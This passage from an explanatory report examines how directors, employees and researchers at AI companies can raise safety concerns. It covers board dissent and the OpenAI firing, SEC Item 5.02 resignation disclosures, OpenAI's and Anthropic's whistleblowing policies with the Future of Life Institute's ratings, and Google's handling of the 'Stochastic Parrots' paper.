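Schizer's testimony supports a board firing a chief executive more than it supports a director writing about one. He said that a board must not tolerate a chief executive who releases a model without a safety review and falsely says that it needed none, even if the model turns out to be safe. He thought it equally unacceptable for a chief executive not to give the board complete and reliable information. The response he described was dismissal. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, and he answered on the assumption that Musk's lawyers would prove their version of the facts, so his answers do not establish what Altman did. OpenAI's lawyer objected that Schizer knew nothing about AI. He replied that he did not need to in order to judge what a nonprofit board is responsible for, which seems right.

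Directors of a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic must balance the stockholders' interests against the public's. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain to Ortutay how this differs from an ordinary corporation. Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him unfit to run a public forum. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price.

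A director of Anthropic who publicly criticised a launch could likewise argue that she was serving one of the interests she is supposed to weigh. That argument might not protect her, because Delaware's lenient test for public benefit corporations like Anthropic applies to directors' decisions, and she would not be making a decision for the company by publishing an article on her own. She would probably have to rely on the general freedom to dissent.

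### Should Toner have published?

Sutskever's view that the paper was close to inappropriate is about how directors ought to behave, not about the law, and several good arguments support it.

One argument against directors publicly criticizing their company is that boards depend on frankness, and executives who expect to read about themselves in a research paper will tell directors less. But Toner's paper revealed nothing from the boardroom. It also can't explain why Altman kept things from the board, since the best-known example, the launch of ChatGPT, came almost a year before the paper.

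Altman argued that the paper could hurt OpenAI in the Federal Trade Commission's investigation. That would be a serious objection if Toner had added facts about how the company collected its data, but she had not. A director writing during an investigation could reasonably let the company's lawyers check the relevant passages for accuracy, without giving them a veto over her conclusions.

Companies also like their directors and executives to tell governments the same thing, and during a negotiation they have good reason to. But OpenAI was badly placed to insist on this. Altman had assured officials that the board could fire him, which meant something only if the directors formed their own view of the company. If officials never hear a director disagree, they cannot easily tell whether the board is independent.

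Toner's seat on the board also conflicted with her research job at Georgetown, which OpenAI presumably knew about when it appointed her. A company that wants an independent expert on its board can hardly expect her to give up her profession, but it can agree on rules with her at the start. She might promise to use only public facts about the company, to show the chair a draft before publication, and to make clear that she is not speaking for the board. Such rules would not have satisfied Altman, who objected to any criticism from a director, but they would have made it harder for him to call the paper a breach of trust.

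The best argument for speaking out is that OpenAI's directors served the public, which could not vote for them or sue them. This argument applies far better to Altman's firing in November than to the paper, which contained nothing about the directors' real worry, their distrust of him. If their duty to the public ever called for an explanation, it was when they fired him, yet they barely gave one. They may have had other reasons for saying so little, but confidentiality did not force them to be so brief, because a board can usually approve the release of its own company's information, and the four of them were a majority of the board.

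Directors who get too little information from the chief executive might also see publicity as their only remaining option, but Delaware law gives them more direct ways to find out what managers are hiding. Tasha McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure worked only if its leaders kept the board informed, and a research paper about costly signals would not have made them do so.

### What a director can do before going public

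A dissenting director can first ask for the documents. She is entitled to the information that the rest of the board receives, and the majority cannot cut her off because she disagrees with them. The law firm Weil drew this conclusion from *Hyde Park Venture Partners v. FairXchange*, a 2023 Delaware ruling in which the judge found that the majority and the company's lawyers may exclude a dissenter only through a process that the law recognises. A company also cannot always make her promise secrecy before she sees the documents. The National Law Review's *Must Designated Business and Corporate Directors Keep Secret* describes a 1993 case in which the court refused a company's request to make a director sign a confidentiality agreement before he inspected its records, although he still owed the company loyalty.

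Any OpenAI director could have asked for the legal advice on GPT-4 Turbo in writing, along with the minutes of the internal board that reviewed new models. That could have settled whether Altman had misreported the advice.

Directors can also talk to staff without the chief executive present, as OpenAI's did. This puts the staff at some risk, and it produces one-sided evidence unless the directors also question the other people involved, which Sutskever had largely not done for his memo.

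A director who dissents alone needs her own lawyer. At Shocking Technologies, the other directors asked the company's outside lawyer what they could do about Michael, and the same lawyer then warned Michael about his conduct. The lawyer was right to warn him, but it was not his job to help Michael build a case. Laster and Zeberkiewicz (2014), writing about directors with ties to large investors, were more hopeful that lawyers could mediate. They urged majorities to deliberate carefully before restricting such a director's rights, and warned these directors that their ties made them vulnerable to claims of disloyalty. An AI safety researcher with friends at a rival company could face much the same suspicion.

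She can ask for a meeting and a vote, though the other directors may refuse. Michael's first request for a special meeting failed, and when the board later met, he felt that his colleagues were stonewalling him. If she gets a vote and loses, she should insist that the minutes record her objection and her reasons, because years later the minutes may be the only evidence that she objected before the harm occurred.

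Directors who have a majority have better options, as *DSM Holdco, Inc. v. Demoulas*, a 2026 Delaware case, shows. Three directors believed that the chief executive was preparing for a fight and that another staff walkout and customer boycott would be disastrous. They formed an executive committee of themselves, which kept his one remaining ally out of their discussions, and then suspended the chief executive while a law firm investigated. OpenAI's directors instead fired Altman first and left their successors to hire investigators. A suspension would have given them time to check Sutskever's memo and prepare an explanation for the staff, though it might not have prevented a conflict. In the DSM case, the chief executive launched a social media campaign through intermediaries, including a website with the directors' personal contact details, and the directors received death threats.

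### Resigning with reasons: the Hewlett-Packard case

A director who has tried all this and failed can resign. At a listed American company, her resignation can force the company to tell the public what the argument was about.

Listed companies use Form 8-K to report important events to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. Item 5.02 of the form requires a company to report whenever a director leaves. If she resigned because of a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, and an executive officer knows of the disagreement, the company must also briefly describe the circumstances. It must give her a copy of the description by the day it files it. She may respond with a letter saying whether she agrees, and the company must file the letter within two business days of receiving it. The SEC found that the computer maker Hewlett-Packard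 violated Item 5.02 in 2006 (*In the Matter of Hewlett-Packard Company*, 2007).

Early that year Hewlett-Packard was trying to find out who had been leaking confidential information about its board meetings to the press. Thomas Perkins, a venture capitalist who chaired the board's governance committee, believed he and the company's chairman had agreed to deal with the culprit privately. By April, investigators had tentatively identified a long-serving director as the source, and the chairman decided to take the findings to the whole board.

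The directors met on 18 May. Perkins, who was not the source of the leak, argued repeatedly that the chairman should have spoken to the director privately and that the offence was too minor for a resignation. After about 90 minutes the board voted by secret ballot to ask the director to resign. Perkins objected again, resigned and walked out. The director the board had asked to resign refused.

Four days later Hewlett-Packard reported Perkins's departure without giving a reason. Its lawyers had advised that he had disagreed only with the chairman, not with the company. The SEC rejected this reading because Perkins had objected to how the board handled sensitive information and to a decision it had made by majority vote, so the dispute did concern the company's policies and practices. The agency quoted the board's own minutes, which recorded that Perkins had "restated his strong objections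 to the process". The company could more easily have claimed that he had only lost his temper if the minutes had not recorded his objections.

Hewlett-Packard gave its fuller account only on 6 September, after Perkins and the regulator's staff had begun to ask questions. Even then, its *Form 8-K* (2006) listed the matter under "Other Events". The company settled the following May by agreeing not to break the reporting rules again. It paid no fine and admitted no guilt, according to The Associated Press' *Hewlett-Packard settles SEC claim over director’s resignation tied to spying scandal* (2007).

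The penalty was trivial, and investors waited more than three months for information that the company should have given them in May. They might have waited much longer if Perkins had kept quiet. A director who wants the rule to work should put her reasons in a letter to the chief executive before she leaves, so that no one can later deny knowing about the disagreement. She should tie them to a decision or policy of the company, such as the release of a model before its tests were finished. If she writes only that she has lost confidence in the chief executive, the company can make the argument that Hewlett-Packard's lawyers tried. She should also check the company's description of the dispute as soon as it arrives, because her reply is her only chance to correct it in the company's own filing.

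This route has an advantage over a leak for a director worried about safety, because the company itself publishes the disagreement. But it doesn't entitle her to attach confidential test results to her letter.

### Which AI companies must explain a resignation

Item 5.02 now applies to Anthropic, which completed its stock market offering on 20 November 2026 (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). It did not yet apply when Jay Kreps, the most recent director known to have resigned, left the board in May, and loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, could only presume that he had a conflict of interest. If a director left in the same way today, Anthropic would have to report it, and a report that described no disagreement would mean that the company knew of none, or at least was not admitting to one.

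OpenAI filed a confidential draft for an IPO in June 2026. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* that the company had not decided on the timing and said "it may be a while". A confidential draft does not bring a company under Item 5.02. Until OpenAI has publicly registered securities, a director can resign over a launch and the company does not have to tell anyone why. If the rule had covered OpenAI in November 2023, the company would have had to describe any disagreement that led Toner and McCauley to resign, and they could have replied in the same public record. Instead, Toner gave her first detailed account six months later, on a podcast.

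Even if OpenAI listed its shares, the rule requiring disclosure when a director resigns over a disagreement would cover only the listed company's directors, and the OpenAI Foundation is a separate nonprofit. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, the two directors best placed to object on safety grounds, sit only on the Foundation's board. On an ordinary reading of the rule, either could resign in protest and the company would not have to disclose it. The same goes for the trustees who choose most of Anthropic's board.

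### Who can protect a dissenting director

A director's freedom to speak is of little use if the people she criticises can quickly remove her. Toner faced that risk in 2023. A dissenter on the board of OpenAI's operating company would still depend largely on her colleagues to keep her seat, because most of them also sit on the Foundation's board, which can remove her.

She could also take her concerns to the Foundation's safety committee, which can halt a release and, according to Kolter, has twice asked for a delay. If she persuaded the committee, she would not need to go to the press.

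The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect directors and advise the company's leaders on major decisions, especially those about AI's risks. The company must also notify them before certain important steps. According to loops, these include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring most of the shares. Advance notice lets the trustees ask the directors they elected to intervene, but none of these powers lets the trustees stop a launch.

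The trust can protect a director who speaks up. The founders will probably have a say over four of the seven seats, but not over the three directors the trust elects on its own. If one of those three criticised a launch in public, the founders could not vote her out as long as the trustees supported her. No OpenAI director had that protection in 2023.

It is hard to know how firmly the trustees would stand by her. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and they appoint their own successors by majority vote after notifying a committee of the company's board, according to Zinner. The founders therefore don't choose them. But one trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August to become an Anthropic executive, as Kahn (2026) noted in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar was lenient with the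 company beforehand. Still, a trustee who might like a job there has a reason not to annoy its managers, and a ban on such moves for a year or two would remove that reason.

Of the four remaining trustees, one runs a global health organisation, one runs a national security think tank, one chaired the Federal Reserve, and one studies the expansion of the universe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That may matter when a director asks the trustees to back her on a technical question, such as whether nine days of tests were enough. He also concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

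The trustees are slow to use some of their power. By early October, one of their four board seats had been empty since Kreps resigned in May. As loops pointed out, the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie, so management could win a three-three vote on a launch while a seat was empty.

Trustees have one public outlet, the commentary from the trust that ends Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). The company publishes this report once a year, so it is little use for objecting to an imminent launch. Whether a trustee may speak more freely elsewhere depends partly on the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published when loops called for its release in October.

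## Internal channels for raising safety concerns

For staff who can't resolve a safety concern with their manager, AI companies have set up official channels, typically an anonymous reporting line and a policy on who handles the reports. OpenAI publishes its policy in full and Anthropic publishes part of its own, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published theirs by June 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic explain where a report goes, but neither regularly publishes figures on what happens to reports, so outsiders can't tell how often a report changes a decision.

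### OpenAI's policy, step by step

OpenAI (2026) issued the current version of its Raising Concerns Policy on 12 January. Everyone who works for the company can use it, including interns and contractors. It covers former employees only where EU law requires this, so a researcher who has resigned from the San Francisco office would have to rely on the law alone.

OpenAI distinguishes misconduct from AI safety concerns. Misconduct means breaking a law, a regulation or a company policy, or creating a health and safety risk at work. An AI safety concern is any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society, even if nobody has broken a rule. OpenAI's examples include breaches of its Preparedness Framework, weak safeguards, and gaps in testing or the launch process.

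Ines, the researcher whose company cut short its cyberattack tests, could report this as a safety concern under this policy. To report it as misconduct, she would have to argue that someone had intentionally violated a company policy on testing.

OpenAI staff can report misconduct to their manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, the security investigators or the Integrity Line, a 24-hour reporting service that the company introduced in April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026). The company prefers that staff discuss safety concerns with colleagues first, because judging such concerns takes a lot of context, but they can go to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time.

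The Integrity Line accepts anonymous reports. OpenAI promises that it has no access to metadata that could identify the sender, and investigators can ask the sender questions through the line without learning their identity.

OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the case to an investigator, usually from Compliance, Employee Relations or a security team. The investigator collects documents, interviews the people involved, decides whether anyone broke a rule, and then takes the findings to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome. OpenAI promises the reporter an update within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances, and tells them when it closes the case. In some cases, including those about retaliation or harassment, it may ask the reporter 30 to 45 days later whether they have suffered for speaking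 up.

OpenAI gives safety concerns a lighter review, which it says is "not considered a formal investigation". Compliance staff consult subject experts and try to determine whether "the right decision makers" had enough information. They can conclude that they did, or pass the matter to senior leadership, the internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI promises to tell the person who raised the concern when the review ends, but sets no deadline.

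If Compliance found that the executives who moved the launch knew about the missing twelve days of tests, it could close the case without anyone having asked whether nine days were enough. This is somewhat reasonable, since a compliance officer is in no position to overrule engineers on the length of a test. But Ines thinks the executives decided badly, not that they were uninformed, and the review isn't designed to judge their decision.

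Under OpenAI's policy, no report has to reach the board. The company may notify the Audit Committee of serious misconduct and may send a safety concern to the Safety and Security Committee, but the reporter cannot require it to do either. In its answers for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies twice a year, OpenAI listed board members among the people who accept reports, but the policy's lists of contacts do not include them.

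OpenAI forbids retaliation, including subtle forms such as isolating someone, and threatens offenders with dismissal. It makes an exception for "honest feedback or performance management", which is likely to cause disputes because a vengeful manager can retaliate through a bad performance review. Staff may go to a regulator, the police or Congress without telling the company first. Outside the EU, OpenAI promises no protection for people who talk to journalists, and it lists leaks to the media as misconduct.

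The Future of Life Institute asked companies whether they explicitly protect staff who go to outside parties such as regulators, journalists and campaign groups after internal channels fail. OpenAI answered "full", but its accompanying note mentioned only government agencies, so an employee who relied on that answer and went to a journalist or campaign group could lose her job.

Even the promises OpenAI does make may not be enforceable in court. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that advises insiders at AI companies, warned in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that a company policy creates no legal rights unless it explicitly says so. Most American technology workers have contracts that let the employer dismiss them without giving a reason. An employee fired for reporting a concern would therefore probably need a statute to challenge her dismissal.

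### What changed since 2024

OpenAI (2024) published the first version of its policy on raising concerns in October of that year, after a public row over the agreements it made departing staff sign. Under the three-page policy, an AI safety problem meant a violation of a law or a company policy. OpenAI referred anyone who objected to a launch or another business decision to the team responsible for it, so the complaint would go back to the people it was about.

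AIWI reviewed that version with the help of whistleblowing scholars and lawyers. When the 13-page replacement appeared, AIWI found that OpenAI had at least partly followed eight of its 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. Compliance now coordinates the reports, which reduces the role of the company's lawyers, and safety concerns have their own category and review process. People who report misconduct also have deadlines they can hold the company to, but OpenAI sets none for other reports, so the deadlines are less of a gain than AIWI's assessment suggests. OpenAI said that it had started the revision before it saw the recommendations, so AIWI can't be credited with all of the changes.

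According to AIWI, several gaps remain in OpenAI's policy. A reporter who disagrees with the outcome cannot appeal and has no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee. The policy leaves unclear how independent Compliance is of the executives. Outside the EU, OpenAI doesn't promise to ask for a reporter's consent before sharing their identity. The policy also lacks some commitments that California's new law calls for, such as monthly updates to the reporter and quarterly reports to directors. AIWI acknowledged that OpenAI may do these things without having written them down, but an employee deciding whether to report can only rely on the written policy.

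The newer version omits one meaningful protection from the 2024 version, a sentence that prohibited OpenAI staff from trying to find out who had sent an anonymous report. The promise about metadata does not replace it, because a manager can work out who sent a complaint from its details, without any technical help.

OpenAI also stopped asking staff not to investigate for themselves, which makes it easier for someone like Ines to check her facts before she reports. She should still be careful where she keeps her notes, since the new version lists taking documents outside the company's systems as misconduct unless the law protects it.

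### Anthropic's procedure for breaches of its framework

In December 2025, Anthropic published its policy for reporting suspected breaches of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary safety framework that it has since revised. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) calls the reporting policy partial because Anthropic handles other misconduct, including most lawbreaking, under unreleased policies.

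Employees, directors and apparently outside research partners can use Anthropic's procedure, and can report anonymously through software from the company NAVEX. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. Complaints about the officer go to Anthropic's president.

Anthropic revised the procedure in February 2026. It told the Future of Life Institute that it had added reporting channels and a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach. The informal option is sensible, because many people will hesitate to file a formal report when they aren't sure what the framework requires.

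On its transparency page, Anthropic describes three channels for safety concerns: an emergency system for harmful uses of its products, a general forum for suggesting improvements, and the anonymous line for breaches of the framework. If Ines worked at Anthropic under a promise as vague as her own company's, she would have trouble showing a breach. She could post in the forum, but Anthropic doesn't describe it as anonymous.

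One of the unpublished policies might cover her complaint. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic answered that its whistleblowing policy covers credible safety concerns even if they don't involve a violation of a specific policy. Outsiders cannot check how the company handles such concerns.

A channel for reporting breaches of a safety framework also covers less when the company weakens the framework. The institute's reviewers criticised Anthropic for retreating from its commitment to pause development when it rewrote the Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Once a company withdraws a commitment, employees can no longer use the channel to report a breach of it, even if the withdrawal worries them.

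### What other companies publish

Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy of its own. Google's code of conduct tells staff where to take concerns and forbids retaliation. Google DeepMind described its internal rules much more fully in its response to the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey. It said it acknowledges reports within seven days, gives updates within 30 and reports an outcome within 90, and that staff may go to the board or to regulators if it misses a deadline. In 2026 it said nothing had changed. If the description is accurate, Google DeepMind has the deadlines most favorable to staff of any company in the survey.

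Meta shares its Whistleblower and Complaint Policy with staff and summarises it in a public code of conduct. It told the institute that it was developing a procedure for reporting catastrophic dangers and breaches of its AI safety framework. xAI has published no policy and did not answer the 2026 survey. A year earlier, it said its policy explicitly covered violations of the law but did not tick the box for safety concerns about conduct that breaks no rule.

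The institute found no public policy on raising concerns at DeepSeek or Z.ai. Mistral says it has a formal policy and an anonymous channel but has not released the text or any details. Alibaba covers the subject in a few sentences of its code of ethics.

The table combines the published policies with what the companies told the institute, as of June 2026. The last column gives the institute's average quality score for each policy.

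| Company | What it has published | Safety concerns that break no rule | Deadlines for replying | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its safety framework | Included, by its own account | None found | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | Included, by its own account | 7, 30 and 90 days, by its own account | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Full policy | Included, with a lighter review | 2 business days and 30 days, for misconduct only | 5.4 |
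| Meta | Code of conduct, harassment policy | Included, by its own account | None found | 4.7 |
| xAI | No policy | Not mentioned in its 2025 answers | None | 1.0 |

AIWI has been campaigning since July 2025 for these companies to publish more. Its *Call on AI Companies* (2025) has more than 35 signatories, including Transparency International and several whistleblower support groups. They want each company to publish its full policy and then, as a second level, how many reports it received, what came of them, and how many whistleblowers complained of retaliation. If the policies were public, employees could compare companies before taking a job, and outside experts could point out flaws.

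Companies have reacted very differently. Anthropic published its policy five months later, and AIWI praised it for doing so without being forced to by a scandal. Another company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, would not name the company because he still hoped to work with it. Alphabet and Meta did not reply when Transformer asked whether they would publish their policies.

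The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had lobbied against laws with stronger whistleblower protections because disclosures could expose trade secrets. That worry may be fair for some disclosures, but a company can describe who reads a complaint and how soon they must reply without revealing any trade secrets.

### What the ratings measure

The Future of Life Institute scored each company's policy on 29 criteria, such as whether staff can report anonymously and whether the company promises a reply within three months. It drew most of them from international standards and the EU's whistleblowing directive, and added a few on AI safety. It scored each criterion from 0 to 10, giving 0 where it found no information. The overall score is the average of the scores for five areas: reporting channels, protection, investigation, oversight of the system, and AI safety.

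The institute sent a panel of outside experts the scores and evidence about each company's record and legal structure. The panel graded governance as a whole, giving Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F.

The policy scores are not precise to a tenth of a point, and the top three companies are effectively tied. OpenAI got 0 for anonymous two-way communication, although its policy clearly offers it. Full marks on that point would raise its average from 5.4 to about 5.6, the same as Google DeepMind's.

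The method may also reward secrecy, because publishing a policy lets raters find gaps in it. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all told the Future of Life Institute that they fully protect staff who go outside the company when internal channels fail. In 2026 the institute gave Google DeepMind 10 points for protecting disclosures to the public, OpenAI 5 and Anthropic 0. It did not explain the difference, but it could read the published policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas for Google DeepMind it relied on the survey.

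The people doing the rating also overlap with those campaigning for publication, so AIWI and the index don't provide two independent judgments. The institute and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on its panel, both signed AIWI's call, and AIWI supported the institute's research on the policies. This doesn't make the scores wrong, and readers can check them because the institute publishes them point by point.

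The speak-up culture score in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* covers even less, because it is based on what a company promises in its safety framework. A company that keeps its reporting rules in a separate document may get little credit for them.

Both ratings are based on documents, and the index also uses the companies' own answers. Neither measures what happened to people who reported concerns. The institute said that Meta's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee undermines the company's reasonable scores on paper.

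### Whether the channels work

Staff tend to try the internal route first. About three quarters of people who received SEC awards for their tips had first raised the matter inside their company, according to figures for 2021 that AIWI cites. James Ball, who wrote the Transformer article and has worked with many whistleblowers as a reporter, says almost all of them had tried an official channel before they came to him.

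These figures can't show how often internal reports succeed, because someone whose company fixes the problem has little reason to go to the SEC or a newspaper. They do show that many companies could have dealt with a serious problem early and did not, or at least did not satisfy the person who raised it.

AIWI also cites a figure that 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented involved people who had reported internally first. This doesn't show what share of internal reporters face retaliation. A company can hardly punish someone for a report it doesn't know about, so internal reporters would make up most of the cases even if retaliation were rare. The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels, especially those run by company lawyers, who must act in the company's interest.

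The advice also suits fraud better than it suits a dispute about testing. An accountant with evidence of fraud can take it to the SEC. Ines's disagreement is about how many days of testing are enough, and her colleagues are the people best able to judge whether she is right. If she skips the internal channel, she may find no regulator willing to take the case.

Little is known about what AI company staff think of these channels beyond scattered remarks. One insider told AIWI that it "feels uncomfortable to inquire" about the company's procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. AIWI did not report how many people it had interviewed, and people who talk to a whistleblower organisation are probably more worried than their colleagues. Still, fears like these would be enough to stop staff from using a channel.

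The published policies also allow three failures that could defeat a well-founded report. One is that the person who judges a complaint may share responsibility for the decision being complained about. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer receives reports that the company has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under a procedure Meta was developing, every report would eventually reach its Chief AI Officer, among others. A Chief AI Officer who wants to launch a model on time is poorly placed to judge a complaint that the launch is too early.

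The companies have partly addressed this problem. OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest before it assigns a misconduct case, and Anthropic sends complaints about the officer to the president. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each told the institute that their investigators can look into senior managers without asking for approval. But Anthropic's president is a senior executive too, and the whole leadership may have made a decision such as a launch date together. Letting staff take concerns to a director or trustee outside management would solve more of the problem.

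The second failure is a channel that accepts only reports of broken rules. OpenAI has fixed this on paper, and it defends the lighter review by saying that safety questions are often "subject to good faith disagreements". It asks staff who lose an argument to consider whether the decision followed from good intentions, sound reasoning and real debate. If so, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong." That is reasonable as a general rule, since no company could launch anything if every objector had a veto. It is less reassuring when the objection is that the company cut short the tests that would have informed the debate. The American nuclear regulator and NASA have formal procedures for such technical disagreements, which end in a written decision on the substance.

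The third problem is silence. If Ines hears nothing for two months, she can't tell whether someone has quietly restarted the tests or nobody has read her report, and she may decide that the press is her only option. In a 2021 case unrelated to AI, according to the institute, an Alibaba employee went public after the company ignored her internal complaints that her manager and a client had sexually assaulted her. Alibaba dismissed the manager once her post had spread online. Three months later it dismissed her too, for "spreading false information". Its code of ethics promises that employees who report a problem will not face retaliation.

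Companies could settle much of this argument by publishing results. Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens release annual statistics on their internal reports, according to the institute. Anthropic has gone furthest among the AI developers that the institute graded. It promises internal and external reviews of its reporting procedure, and AIWI noted that it once gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, some informal information about how the procedure was used. A count of reports alone would not be enough, because a low number could mean that little goes wrong or that nobody trusts the channel. To help distinguish the two, companies could also publish the share of reporters who stay anonymous and the number of safety concerns that led them to change or delay something.

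## Company review of research that staff want to publish

AI companies usually require their researchers to get approval before they submit a paper to a journal or conference. A good review catches trade secrets, private data and mistakes before publication. Review also lets the company soften or block findings that embarrass it, and outsiders seldom learn when this happens. In the best-documented case, Google in 2020 ordered researchers to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take their names off it. Helen Toner could publish her criticism of OpenAI through her university job, but most company researchers have no outside job that would let them do the same.

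### The steps of a review

Companies review research differently and rarely publish their rules in full. Google's *The AI Principles Review Process* outlines one procedure, which covered research papers as well as product ideas. Reviewers weighed the likely benefits and harms, looked at how Google had decided similar cases, consulted experts on privacy, security and fairness, and then decided whether the work should go ahead.

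The table sets out the usual steps, with the proper purpose of each and the way a company could misuse it.

| Step | Proper purpose | How it can suppress a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | The right people see the draft in good time | Managers enforce the deadline only against unwelcome papers |
| Trade secrets | Rivals don't learn a valuable method | Reviewers treat a product's weaknesses as secrets |
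| Privacy and law | The paper exposes nobody's data and uses legal terms correctly | Lawyers soften the findings along with the legal claims |
| Dangerous detail | Readers can't copy an attack | Reviewers cut the result as well as the recipe |
| Quality | Authors fix errors and cite the relevant work | Critical papers face a higher standard than flattering ones |
| Sign-off and appeal | Someone weighs the comments and decides | The manager of the criticised product decides, and nobody can overrule that |

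Suppose Ines, whose company cut short its cyberattack tests, writes a paper showing that short tests miss abilities that longer ones reveal. A reviewer could reasonably ask her to leave out working attack code and the name of an unreleased model. Neither cut would undermine her finding, but dropping the comparison between short and long tests would remove the evidence for it.

Ines could judge such a request more easily if the company had written criteria, because she could ask which one her paper failed to meet. Written reasons would let her correct a mistake or dispute the objection, and a deadline for reviewers would stop the company from blocking the paper by never answering. She would also want to know who asked for each change, since a security engineer and the product's manager have very different motives. Anonymous review can be legitimate, and academic journals use it, but a journal's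 editor doesn't usually work for the company whose product the paper criticises. To protect its reviewers, a company could withhold their names and still disclose their roles.

The strongest sign of suppression is easier review for papers that flatter the company. Ines can't check for this because she sees only the comments on her own work. Someone with access to all the reviews would have to compare them.

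### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

In September 2020 Timnit Gebru, who led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, asked Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, whether she had written anything about the ethics of large language models. These are AI systems that learn to produce text from huge collections of writing, and Google already used one, called BERT, in its search engine. Bender had written nothing on the subject, so the two decided to write a paper together. Mitchell, three other members of the Google team and one of Bender's students joined them. Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, reconstructed what followed.

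"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" reported no new experiments. It drew on earlier studies of the energy that large language models consume and of the biases in data sets too large for anyone to check. The title compared the models to parrots, which repeat words without understanding them. The draft mentioned Google's BERT more than a dozen times but also discussed OpenAI's GPT-3. Mitchell expected readers to find the paper boring.

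Google's managers knew about the project early. Gebru told the communications department and Jeff Dean, the head of research, who replied that he "would definitely learn from reading it". Gebru submitted the draft for internal review on 7 October and got approval a day later, Vice reported, and the authors sent it to a conference.

In late November an executive, Megan Kacholia, called Gebru to a video meeting at short notice. She told Gebru to retract the paper or remove her own name and those of her Google colleagues by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving. Kacholia gave the objections to Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, in a document that he was allowed to read aloud to Gebru but not to send her. By Gebru's account, the objections were that the authors treated some topics "casually" and painted too bleak a picture, and that Google had engineered its own uses of language models to avoid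 the problems they described.

Gebru wrote a six-page reply and asked how she could revise the paper. On 30 November Kacholia asked her only to confirm that she would comply. The next day Gebru offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future papers. Otherwise, she said, she would leave once she had made sure her team could cope. She also wrote to an internal mailing list for women and their allies, accusing Google of "silencing marginalized voices" and telling colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because it made no difference.

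Kacholia rejected Gebru's conditions and ended her employment the following night. She wrote that parts of Gebru's message to the mailing list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

### Resignation or dismissal

Google maintained that Gebru had resigned, while she said the company had fired her. In an email published in full in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, Dean told staff that he accepted "her decision to resign". Gebru had threatened to leave at a later date to be agreed with Google, but Google ended her job immediately. Vice argued that California law counts this as a dismissal when an employee has given a date for leaving. Gebru had apparently not given one, so the legal point is less clear than Vice suggested. But her own manager had not heard of any resignation, so it is hard to call her departure one in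 the ordinary sense of the word.

Dean gave two reasons for rejecting the paper, which Google had already approved. One was that the authors had shared it only a day before the conference's deadline, although Google required two weeks for review. Gebru's colleagues responded with data from Google's review system showing that most approvals came just before the deadline and 41% came after it. If those figures are right, Google held Gebru to a rule that it routinely let other authors break.

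Dean's other reason was the paper's quality, which he criticized for ignoring newer research on making models more efficient and less biased. His criticism may have been fair, and the conference's later decision to accept the paper does not refute it. But authors normally fix missing citations by adding them. Gebru had asked what to change, and Google responded by repeating its order.

Google also offered the option of removing the names, which would not have solved the problem if the paper had contained a trade secret or a dangerous method. The company was evidently protecting its reputation. It is entitled to keep its name off work it considers poor, but it should then be able to tell the authors in writing what is wrong with it.

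Gebru's conflict with Google went beyond the paper. She had often criticised how the company treated women and Black employees, and some colleagues found her confrontational. Google said managers had held back details of the feedback partly because they feared she would spread it around the company. Simonite could not establish who had decided to stop the paper or exactly why. Because of the secrecy, the decision looked like censorship and Google could not show otherwise.

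The conference published the paper in March 2021. Seven people had worked on it, but Language Log's *Stochastic parrots* lists four authors: Bender, her student Angelina McMillan-Major, Gebru, and "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

### Sensitive topics and a positive tone

Three weeks after Gebru's exit, Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020) reported that Google had added another review step that year. Researchers had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before they took up certain subjects, including face analysis, China, the oil industry, self-driving vehicles, and bias in Google's own services. Reuters could not determine whether the "Stochastic Parrots" paper had gone through this review.

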